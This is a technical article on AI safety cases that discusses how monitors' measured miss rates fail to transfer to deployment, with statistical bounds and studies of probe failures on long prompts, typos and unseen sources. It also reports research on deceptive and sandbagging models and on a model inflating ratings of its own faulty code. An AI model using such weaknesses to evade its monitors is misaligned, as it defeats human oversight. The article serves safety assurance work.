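# How safety cases should discount monitor evidence validated only in distribution

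## Safety cases, monitors and what a measured miss rate says

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have long had to write safety cases, and developers of advanced AI have taken up the practice since 2024. An AI developer's safety case often includes the claim that a monitor, a classifier that flags harmful behaviour by an AI system or its users, would catch such behaviour. The developer tests the monitor on examples, counts how many harmful ones it missed, and offers the count as evidence. But the examples usually differ from the cases the monitor will process in use, so the count supports the safety claim less well than it appears to. Estimating how much less requires both statistics and judgement.

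### Where safety cases come from

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. At the same time, the regulator stopped checking plants against prescribed rules and instead set goals, leaving each operator to choose how to show that its plant met them. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways did so after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988. Most writers cite a definition from a UK defence standard. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles and built it around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*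 (2026).

Safety cases have critics. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan warned that a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues concede that industries use safety cases because the idea looks sound, without conclusive evidence of their effect.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers of the most capable AI systems should write safety cases too. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in the same year, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety policies. Google DeepMind (2025) committed to releasing a model with critical capabilities to the general public only after a corporate governance body had approved its safety case. The current version of that policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), requires a supplemental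 safety case for a model that reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. This safety case informs the assessment of the risk that remains after precautions. The policy lists monitoring among the precautions, so a release can depend partly on evidence of a monitor's accuracy.

Some safety engineers think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following much of the practice it refers to. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases tend to justify a finished system by the failure of tests to find anything wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions its makers took throughout development, and that testing is one step among many. Their objection applies directly to monitors, since a clean test result may be most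 of the evidence a developer has for one.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Writers of safety cases commonly divide them into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions: a claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something, evidence is an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, such as test results, and an argument is the rule that connects the two. The claims form a tree, and the top claim might be "this model does not pose an unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks when the public uses it through the company's app". The claims below it together imply it, and one of them might be "the monitor flags nearly all attempts to use the model for cyberattacks". The test results are at the bottom of the tree.

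Buhl and colleagues stress that the top claim of a safety case has to concern an outcome. Testing a monitor with the best available techniques is a procedure, so the safety case still has to explain why the result makes the system safe enough. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. A missing step therefore weakens the case even if nobody has shown that the step is false.

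Such steps are easy to overlook, because a test result and the conclusion people draw from it often sound alike. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) summarizes their method for building these arguments, which requires the writer of a safety case to state the two separately. The "measured claim" states what the evidence is, and the "useful claim" states what it means for safety. An argument step connects them, with its own justification and usually a side-claim that gives the conditions under which the step is valid. Anyone may challenge the step with a defeater, a specific reason why it might be wrong, and the writer must then refute the defeater or openly accept it as residual risk.

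*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review, which took about four person-months, of a published argument that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers praised the evaluations as thoughtful but found missing side-claims and unanswered defeaters. One premise was that an AI system would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. The reviewers gave the counterexample of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, without any stealth. This counterexample doesn't dispute the test scores, but it weakens the inference from those scores to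 the conclusion that the model is safe.

### What a monitor does, and its two kinds of error

Monitors for language models come in two main forms. One is a second language model with a prompt that specifies what to look for. The other is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers that model computes as it processes text. Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models. It also describes a combination of the two forms, in which the probe classifies clear cases alone and passes doubtful ones to a language model.

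A probe gives each case a score. If the score is above a threshold, the monitor flags the case and the developer can act, for instance by stopping the reply. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor does not flag. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it does flag. As the threshold is lowered, the miss rate falls or stays the same, while the false alarm rate rises or stays the same. The direction reverses for monitors that score safety instead of danger. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, the alarm goes off when the score drops below the threshold, so raising the threshold brings more false alarms.

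A developer could bring the miss rate to zero by flagging everything, but harmless use is so much more common than harmful use that even a small false alarm rate produces many false alarms. With a million harmless conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% produces a thousand false alarms daily. The problem is acute in cybersecurity, where an attacker's request can look much like a defender's. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary harmless traffic. They chose the thresholds on one set of prompts and measured the errors on other sets, so that good results would not come from tuning on the test prompts. A miss rate holds only for the threshold at which it was measured, so the old figure no longer applies if a developer later raises a danger-scoring monitor's threshold to spare users false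 alarms.

A miss rate also depends on which harmful cases the monitor was tested on. A monitor may miss one in a thousand crude requests for malware and one in three requests that an expert has split into innocent-looking parts, so its overall miss rate depends on how often each kind of request occurs. The false alarm rate likewise depends on which harmless cases are used, but developers can easily measure it on a sample of real traffic, because almost all of that traffic is harmless. Kramár and colleagues included user traffic, stripped of personal information, among their harmless examples. Their harmful examples came from sets of attack prompts, existing jailbreaks (prompts that users have devised to get round a model's safeguards) and automated red teaming, in which software searches for attacks that get through.

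Real harmful cases are hard to collect. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, reviewers would have to read about 30 million to find 300. If the monitor picked out candidates for them, the collection would lack the cases that the monitor misses. For some dangers, such as an AI system that sabotages its developer's research, there may be few real cases or none. Developers therefore stage cases by writing harmful requests, paying people to attack the model, or instructing a model to misbehave in a simulated setting. Staged evaluations also involve approximations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes whose developers used simulated environments with simulated tool responses and took their labels from a language model judge. The evaluation left out stretches of text that the judge had not labelled. The paper lists as open problems both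 transfer to other deployed systems and robustness against a model that deliberately tries to evade the probe.

### Three hundred transcripts and no misses

If a developer tests a monitor on 300 staged transcripts of harmful behaviour and it flags every one, the observed miss rate is zero. The true rate could still be above zero, since a monitor that misses one case in 500 would pass such a test more often than not. The developer can, however, calculate how high the true rate could be before a test with no misses becomes implausible.

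Let q be the true miss rate on transcripts of this kind. If the transcripts are independent of one another, the monitor catches each with probability 1 − q and catches all 300 with probability (1 − q)^300. For q = 0.5% that probability is about 22%, so a clean test would be no surprise. For q = 2% it is about 0.2%. The usual convention draws the line at 5%, which means solving

(1 − q)^300 = 0.05, or q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

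The upper bound on the miss rate is thus about 1%, at 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were above 1%, a test of this size would find no misses less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this monitor's rate is below 1%; that probability also depends on prior beliefs about the monitor. A single miss among the 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

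Medicine has a shortcut for the same calculation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication not seen in n patients may still have a probability as high as 3/n. For n = 300 that gives 1% again. A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many clean tests. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, recount that the computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail no more than once in 1,000.

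Bishop and Povyakalo also set out the assumptions that the engineering standard IEC 61508 attaches to this bound. There must be more than 100 tests and no failures, and the 300 transcripts satisfy both conditions. The tests must also be independent, which is less certain. If the developer wrote ten scenarios and had a language model reword each one thirty times, and the monitor treats all rewordings of a scenario alike, the transcripts count as only ten tests and the bound is about 26%. Finally, the tester must be able to recognise failures reliably. That is simple when a person wrote the transcript to be harmful, but harder when a judge model decides which transcripts are harmful, because a harmful transcript that the judge calls harmless is never counted as a miss.

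The remaining assumption, which the standard lists first, is that the test cases have the same distribution as the cases the system meets in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo state that the bound cannot be used if the two distributions differ. This is because the formula covers only sampling error, the chance that 300 draws from a source happen to look better than the source as a whole. It has no term for the possibility that future cases come from somewhere else.

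Suppose one in ten harmful cases in real use is of a kind missing from the 300 test transcripts, such as very long sessions, and the monitor misses half of those. Its miss rate in use is then at least 5%, five times the bound, even though the developer made no mistake in the test or the arithmetic. If the developer tested 3,000 transcripts from the same source and the monitor missed none, the bound would fall to 0.1%, but the miss rate in use would still be at least 5%.

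### The premise that carries the result over

Call the process that produced the test cases the validation distribution, P, and the process that will produce the cases the monitor meets in use the deployment distribution, Q. Any difference between them is a distribution shift. The inference from the test to the safety claim then runs as follows:

1. The monitor's miss rate under P is low.
2. P resembles Q in everything that matters to the monitor.
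3. Therefore the monitor's miss rate under Q is low.

The 300 transcripts support premise 1 and supply a figure for it, but they provide no evidence for premise 2. The transfer argument must give separate reasons for premise 2. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the clean test belongs to the measured claim, line 3 is the useful claim, and premise 2 is the side-claim that permits the step from the measured claim to the useful one.

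Premise 2 can hold even if staged transcripts differ from real ones in many ways, as long as the differences don't affect the score, as with the names of the people in them. But a difference that a human reader would hardly notice may greatly affect a probe's score, because the probe works on activations rather than text. The premise can fail: Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and length is only one of the ways in which test cases and real cases differ.

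Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measuring evidence by comparing how probable it would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. This measure shows how a weak transfer argument weakens the evidence. Suppose the claim is that the monitor misses few harmful cases in use, and that a monitor that meets this claim would pass the staged test 90% of the time. If monitors that fail in use would pass it only 2% of the time, a clean result is 45 times likelier from a good monitor than from a bad one, and someone who started at even odds should end up about 98% confident in the claim. If the staged cases are so easy or artificial that monitors that fail in use would pass 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and the same person should end up 60% confident, even though the test result and the 1% bound are the same.

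The discount is the reduction in support caused by the difference between P and Q. If premise 2 holds completely, there is no discount, and the developer can use the 1% figure unchanged. If there is no reason to believe premise 2, the miss rate in use could be anything up to 100%, whatever the test result. Developers are usually between these extremes. Their staged cases resemble real ones in some respects and their argument for transfer is incomplete, so they still have to decide how much a clean test should count.

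## How test examples differ from the cases a monitor meets

The effect of a difference between the validation distribution P and the deployment distribution Q depends on which figure the safety case uses. If harm is rarer in use than in the test, a larger share of the alarms will be false, but the miss rate may not change. If harm takes subtler forms in use, the miss rate goes up. To separate these effects, this section uses x for a case, such as a conversation, and y for its correct label, harmful or harmless.

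### A different mix of cases

In covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, while the correct label of each input stays the same. In symbols, P(x) ≠ Q(x) but P(y | x) = Q(y | x). The effect on the miss rate is easy to calculate if the developer sorts harmful cases into kinds. Let w₁ be the share of harmful cases that belong to the first kind and m₁ the monitor's miss rate on that kind, and so on for the others. Then

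miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Covariate shift changes how common each kind of case is but not the monitor's miss rate on each kind, provided the kinds are narrow enough that the mix within each stays the same. For example, a monitor might miss 1% of easy cases, such as blunt requests for malware, and 30% of hard ones, such as requests spread over a long conversation.

| Easy cases | Hard cases | Overall miss rate |
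|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 2.45% |
| 80% | 20% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 24.2% |

The monitor is the same in every row. If the developer tests on the mix in the top row and half of the harmful cases in use are hard, the miss rate in use is more than six times the rate measured in testing. A developer who measured easy and hard cases separately can calculate the overall miss rate for any other mix, but can't do so from the overall figure of 2.45% alone. Staged test sets probably have a mix closer to the top row's, because the people who assemble them need cases with undisputed labels, and blatant cases are often also easy to detect.

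Medicine calls this problem spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, warned that a diagnostic test looks better than it is when researchers try it on people who are plainly ill or plainly well. In practice, doctors order the test when they are unsure whether a patient is ill.

Hospitals used a model from the American health-records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays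 in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

Case mix may not be the whole explanation, because the Michigan researchers and Epic also defined sepsis differently. In 2022, according to the health news site STAT, Epic changed the model's definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Epic model's AUROC was 0.87 when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted, but 0.62 when only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. It fell to 0.53 for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The whole-stay score was high partly because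 it included patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. A monitor test may have the same flaw if its harmful cases come from incidents that somebody had already noticed.

### How common harm is

The share of harmful cases can change while the harmful cases themselves, and the harmless ones, stay just as they were. Statisticians call this label shift: P(y) ≠ Q(y), but P(x | y) = Q(x | y). Since the miss rate is a share of the harmful cases only, it does not move. The false alarm rate does not move either, for the corresponding reason. The figure that suffers is precision, the share of alarms that are real. If h is the share of all cases that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

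precision = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f].

Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of harmful cases than real traffic does. In the benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), for example, 47% of the 105,000 prompts are malicious. A monitor with a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 99.9% on such a set. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the same monitor's precision falls below 1%, and reviewers face about 105 false alarms for every harmful conversation it flags.

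A safety case that claims only that the monitor flags most harmful behaviour can still hold if the monitor raises many false alarms. But an alarm usually prevents harm only if a person or system responds to it properly, and people who find nothing in a hundred alarms may give the next one little attention. If the developer raises the alarm threshold to reduce their workload, the monitor may miss a larger share of harmful behaviour.

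### What counts as harmful

Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes, so P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). Suppose test labelers mark a transcript as harmful if it contains working attack code, while the safety case counts it as harmful if it gives attackers substantial help. A transcript that gives substantial help through detailed advice but contains no code is then harmless in the test but harmful in the safety case. The miss rate and false alarm rate accurately measure how well the monitor detects working attack code, but not how well it detects substantial help. A larger test labeled by the same rule will not correct this.

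Test examples of deception are hard to label because the text alone often does not show whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they need to evaluate a detector. The paper considers several workarounds and judges them valuable but insufficient alone.

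Even for behaviour that is easier to define, checking labels takes a lot of work. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, released a dataset of model transcripts for testing monitors. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found misbehaviour in 1,676. The other 8,229 are probably harmless, but METR estimates that 6% of their labels, about 490, are wrong. A tester who trusted those labels would count hundreds of transcripts that contain misbehaviour as harmless, and would record a false alarm each time the monitor caught one. METR reports its monitoring results only on the reviewed transcripts.

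Because a probe's input is the model's activations and not the text, it can suffer a kind of concept shift even when people agree completely on the labels. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. The probes partly separated right answers from wrong ones when the training and test data came from the same source. They did less well when the tested dataset was left out of training, and largely failed when trained on a different task. Probes trained afresh on each dataset still performed well, so the activations still contained the information, but the relation between activations and correctness had changed, most of all in datasets with long answers.

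### Cases with no counterpart in the test

Reweighting test results can correct for a change in the mix of cases only if the test included every kind of case. The density ratio is how many times likelier a case is in deployment (Q) than in the test distribution (P). If a case can occur under Q but not under P, this ratio is infinite, and there are no test results for that case to reweight.

The clearest measurements concern prompt length. Kramár and colleagues compared sixteen classifiers of cyberattack requests: thirteen probes and three prompted Gemini models. They used no long prompts to train the probes or set the thresholds, except for one probe that they trained on long prompts for comparison. They then built long test prompts by placing a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of software code. The harmless long prompts, made in a similar way, averaged more than 900,000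 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

Every classifier missed between 8% and 16% of short attacks, but miss rates on long attacks ranged from zero to 99%. The linear probe that averages its score over all tokens did worst on long attacks, presumably because a short harmful request hardly affects an average over so much code. Two other probes each missed about 10% of short attacks, so a developer who looked only at short prompts would have had no reason to prefer either. On long attacks, a standard attention probe, which takes a weighted average over tokens with weights learned in training, missed 88%, while a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program-search system, missed 5%.

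However, a low miss rate on long prompts didn't prove that a monitor was good. One probe missed none of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts, so it flagged long prompts more or less regardless of content.

A test set can also lack a whole source of examples, which is harder to notice than a lack of long prompts. Fomin collected 18 public datasets of ordinary requests and of attacks, including instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. He� first used ordinary cross-validation, which trains a probe on part of the pooled data and tests it on the rest, so every dataset contributes to both parts. Fomin then left one dataset out of training and tested the probe on it. For probes on four language models, the AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 in cross-validation, but between 0.829 and 0.920 when the test dataset was left out of training.

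Fomin gives a plausible reason for the gap. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can do well by detecting where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the activations 89% of the time. But the gap persisted among datasets that contain both classes. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers depend less on the data's source did not close it, and removing the 14 most suspicious features barely changed the AUROC, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

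The loss also varied a great deal between datasets. When Fomin left a dataset out of training, accuracy on it fell from 97.9% to 96.7% in one case and from 94.5% to 69.1% in another. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents without having trained on it, while the probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of them.

### Examples the monitored model would not have produced

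A language model's policy is its rule for choosing what to write next. Text that the model generates under the conditions of use is on-policy. Transcripts that people or other models wrote are off-policy, and so are turns that a tester inserts into a conversation as though the model had written them. Transcripts in which the model misbehaves because a tester told it to are borderline, since the model wrote them but in response to a prompt it would not receive in use. These departures from on-policy text are all covariate shifts in the formal sense, but they need separate treatment because a reader can easily overlook them.

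Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation. They gave five models the same 20 prompts and then had each model process all the responses. Every model's entropy was lowest on its own responses. The difference was close to zero for the smallest models they tried and grew with size. They also kept the model and chat format fixed and replaced the assistant's turns with another model's. The activation directions that tracked entropy in the two cases were almost perpendicular. This shows that the author of a transcript can affect the activations from which a probe computes its score. It does not show how much accuracy a probe would lose, because they did not test any monitor for harmful behaviour.

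Staged transcripts may also contain accidental traces of how testers made them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether earlier assistant turns were their own. When the inserted turns described seriously misaligned actions, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly disowned 88% of them. In other tests, part of this apparent skill came from hidden formatting tags that the test software had added to the messages. Removing the tags substantially changed the results. A probe trained on such transcripts could learn to detect the tags.

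The obvious remedy is to use on-policy examples, but these are hard to get for the behaviour that matters most. Wang and colleagues had no proper control group for their misaligned transcripts because they struggled to get the models to produce seriously misaligned ones of their own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar compromise. Probes meant to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, were trained on transcripts from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that had been told to underperform at school mathematics. This model was weaker than the ones under investigation, so even its honest attempts could look like underperformance. But generating the transcripts with the investigated models would plausibly have increased variance and made the models harder to compare.

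Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, prompted a model to give both a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question and kept the pairs that a judge model could verify. About 90% of the questions yielded a usable pair. The answers were closer in style to the model's normal output than the ready-made ones in their dataset, but the researchers note that they are still not strictly on-policy, because they kept only verified pairs and the model lied on request.

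Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested how well probes detect each kind of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one dataset, the system prompt told the model to deceive or to be honest. In the other, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction. Probes trained and tested on instructed deception separated deceptive from honest responses perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. On spontaneous deception, the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on spontaneous deception. The latter scored 0.999 on instructed deception, so even for them the instructed test overstated performance on spontaneous cases.

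The loss was far greater when the probes had to sort responses into fabrication, omission and honesty. Probes trained on instructed deception made no errors on held-out instructed cases but recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous deception. A fabrication that a probe mistook for an omission would still raise an alarm, so these figures do not show how many fabrications would go undetected. The experiment covers only one model. A judge model labelled the spontaneous cases and agreed with a human rater on 82% to 85% of a sample, so label errors may explain some of the gap.

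### Monitors that rate their own actions

Some AI agents check their own work, for instance by reviewing code they have just written before someone merges it. A fixed set of test examples can then mislead the developer, because the monitor's output depends on whether it is judging its own action. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied ten models as monitors of code and computer use. They varied who had produced an action and whether it appeared in the user's turn of a fresh conversation or in the assistant's turn, as it would if the model had just taken it.

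In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for software problems, and the software's own test suite determined which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its patches in a fresh conversation, the AUROC for telling good patches from bad was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated a patch one turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it did both in the same response. The errors were mostly inflated ratings for faulty patches. In another experiment, on patches made insecure by instructions hidden in the code, rating a patch in the conversation where it was written made approval five times more likely.

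When a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated GPT-5's patches in the same two formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who ran the conventional test, on code the monitor had not written, would therefore wrongly conclude that a self-checking format did no harm. Ratings shifted a lot when the conversation itself implied that the model had written the patch, but little when the model was merely told so.

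Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and had few examples of models taking seriously harmful actions unprompted, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is uncertain. Moving the action into a fresh conversation restored most of the accuracy, and this is easy to do whatever the size of the effect. For a safety case, the format in which the developer tested the monitor is therefore part of P and should match the format in which the monitor is used.

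### Good ranking and poor alarms

Many of these results are AUROCs, which a safety case cannot use directly. An AUROC measures how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones, averaged over all thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one. If a shift lowered every score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but the monitor could miss most of the harm it used to catch.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found a smaller effect of this sort with ordinary typing errors. They tested a probe for malicious prompts that reads a single point at the end of the user's message, and added an average of 3.3 character changes per message, such as a neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but at a threshold that gives 1% false alarms, the miss rate rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. Resetting the threshold could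 not undo the loss, because the scores of malicious prompts had shifted more than those of harmless ones. The mix of errors was a stress test, and David and colleagues do not claim that it matches what users type.

A study of robots shows the same gap for false alarms. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe to warn that a simulated robot arm was about to fail. The arm was controlled by OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the arm's success rate from 57% to 17%. In the failed episodes, the probe ranked the steps just before failure above earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. But with the warning threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores from clear-image episodes, the same probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per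 clear-image episode. Warnings were active in only 2.6% of steps, but each episode has many steps, so even this low rate produced several interruptions.

Some of those warnings may have been justified, since the arm often failed with clear images too. The AUROC is also probably too high, because the training and test episodes shared tasks, starting positions and random seed. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC was 0.689. A third change, to the colours, caused no failures, so the probe had none to miss. A list of completed tests can include a shift like this even though it provides no evidence about the miss rate.

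The way a developer sets a monitor's threshold determines whether false alarms or misses increase after a distribution shift. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their lie detectors' thresholds to reach chosen detection rates, up to 99%, and recorded the false alarms. When they trained a detector on one dataset and used it on another, false alarms could rise to impractical levels. If they had fixed the false alarm rate instead, as David and colleagues did, the same weakness would have appeared as misses. A report that gives only one of the two rates after a shift can therefore omit the entire loss in performance.

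### Which shifts cost most

The studies use different measures and mostly small open models, so they can't be strictly ranked, but a few results can be roughly compared. Like Fomin, David and colleagues left whole datasets out of training. On the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, their single-point probe detected only 38.9% of malicious prompts at 1% false alarms, even though they reset the threshold for each dataset. It had detected 97.4% in ordinary cross-validation. Detection therefore fell by 58 percentage points on prompts from a new source, compared with 12 points for typing errors. Very long prompts lowered the standard attention probe's detection by 78 points, at a threshold that Kramár and colleagues had set by a different rule. On this evidence, detection falls more when examples come from a source or have a length missing from the training data than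 when familiar examples are slightly changed. The effect of moving from instructed to spontaneous deception lies somewhere between, depending on whether the probe must identify the type of deception.

*Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model has mixed up which obligation belongs to whom in a passage. Trained once and then left unchanged, the probes kept their advantage over the model's own confidence on all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of interfering material was new, and on five of the six when two of these changed at once. Both methods may still have become worse, so this result doesn't show that the probes stayed accurate. Researchers often choose a shift because they expect it to cause trouble, so the average performance loss in published studies is likely to overstate what a typical developer should expect.

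Accuracy on the original test poorly predicted accuracy after the shift. In cross-validation, the AUROCs of Fomin's probes on the four language models were within 0.003 of one another, but they were 0.09 apart once datasets were left out. Luikham's probes made no errors on instructed cases but missed most spontaneous fabrications. When test scores are close to perfect, they are too similar to distinguish monitors that will transfer from those that will not.

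Knowing how a monitor computes its score can help predict which changes in its input will cause mistakes. A probe that averages over the whole prompt is an unpromising choice for long prompts, even if it is accurate on short ones, and a probe that reads only the last token is vulnerable to errors near the end of a message. David and colleagues found that probes that combine information from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point to their bundle of typing errors. But when they put an error in every second word, the one that weights all tokens equally lost 17 points, more than the single-point probe did. No design was best against every change, so anyone making a transfer argument has to name the differences they expect and explain how their particular monitor handles them.

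Leaving out one source at a time is a practical way to test such an argument without deployment data. Fomin cautions that if all the datasets in a collection come from similar methods, the measured gap understates the monitor's loss of performance in deployment, and if they are unlike real traffic, the gap may be too large or too small. The test also measures only natural variation between sources, not the effect of an adversary who looks for the monitor's weak points.

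## Statistical bounds that carry a miss rate to a new distribution

A developer who can bound how far the deployment distribution Q differs from the validation distribution P can calculate the highest possible miss rate in deployment. The algebra is short, but the bound on the difference is hard to justify when harmful cases are rare. The first miss-rate bounds below assume that P and Q cover only harmful cases and that each case has the same correct label under both. The measured miss rate, r, is 1%. If r is an upper confidence limit, such as the one from 300 clean transcripts, the results hold with the same confidence.

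### Three ways to limit the difference

Let M be the set of harmful cases that the monitor misses. The measured miss rate is P(M) = r, and the miss rate in use is Q(M).

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of cases. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no cases in common. Since M is one such set, its two probabilities differ by at most TV:

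Q(M) ≤ r + TV.

With a TV distance of 0.1, the miss rate in use is at most 11%. This is the tightest bound possible without further information, because the shift from P to Q might move a tenth of the probability from cases the monitor catches to cases it misses. If the test leaves out one kind of harmful case and the other cases in use follow P, the TV distance is the missing kind's share of harmful cases in use. For example, it is 0.1 if one in ten harmful cases in use is of that kind.

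This distance has two common definitions, one of which gives values twice as large as the other. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses the larger one, and its first theorem adds the full distance to the error, so the same shift would give a bound of 21%. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses the smaller one. A safety case that quotes a distance therefore has to state which definition it uses.

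A second bound uses the density ratio, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). Suppose this ratio is never above B. The miss rate in use is the sum of Q(x) over the missed cases, and Q(x) = w(x)P(x), so

Q(M) = Σ w(x)P(x) ≤ B · Σ P(x) = B · r,

with both sums running over M. If no case is more than 20 times likelier in use than in the test, the miss rate in use is at most 20%. If some harmful cases in use could never have occurred in the test, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound.

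The chi-squared divergence, χ², limits the typical size of the ratio instead of its maximum. It is the average of (w − 1)² over cases drawn from P. Let m be 1 for a missed case and 0 for a caught one. Because w averages 1 under P, the change in the miss rate, Q(M) − r, equals the average of (w − 1)(m − r). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of (w − 1)² is χ² and that of (m − r)² is r(1 − r), so

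Q(M) ≤ r + √(χ² · r(1 − r)).

For χ² = 4 this gives 0.01 + √(4 × 0.0099), or about 21%. The density ratio averaged over cases in use is 1 + χ², so χ² = 4 means an average ratio of five. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, obtain an equivalent formula by reducing the worst case to a problem with two outcomes, here "caught" and "missed". Their radius is half of χ², so χ² = 4 corresponds to a radius of 2 in their paper.

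| Limit on the difference | Bound if r = 1% | Bound if r = 0.1% | What the safety case must defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV ≤ 0.1 | 11% | 10.1% | The test represents at least 90% of harmful use |
| Density ratio ≤ 20 | 20% | 2% | No harmful case is more than 20 times likelier in use than in the test |
| χ² ≤ 4 | 21% | 6.4% | The density ratio, averaged over harmful use, is at most five |

More testing from the same source can lower the density-ratio bound much more than the total variation bound. If a larger test reduces the measured miss rate from 1% to 0.1%, the density-ratio bound falls tenfold, but the total variation bound barely changes because the monitor might still miss everything in the tenth of harmful use that the test doesn't represent.

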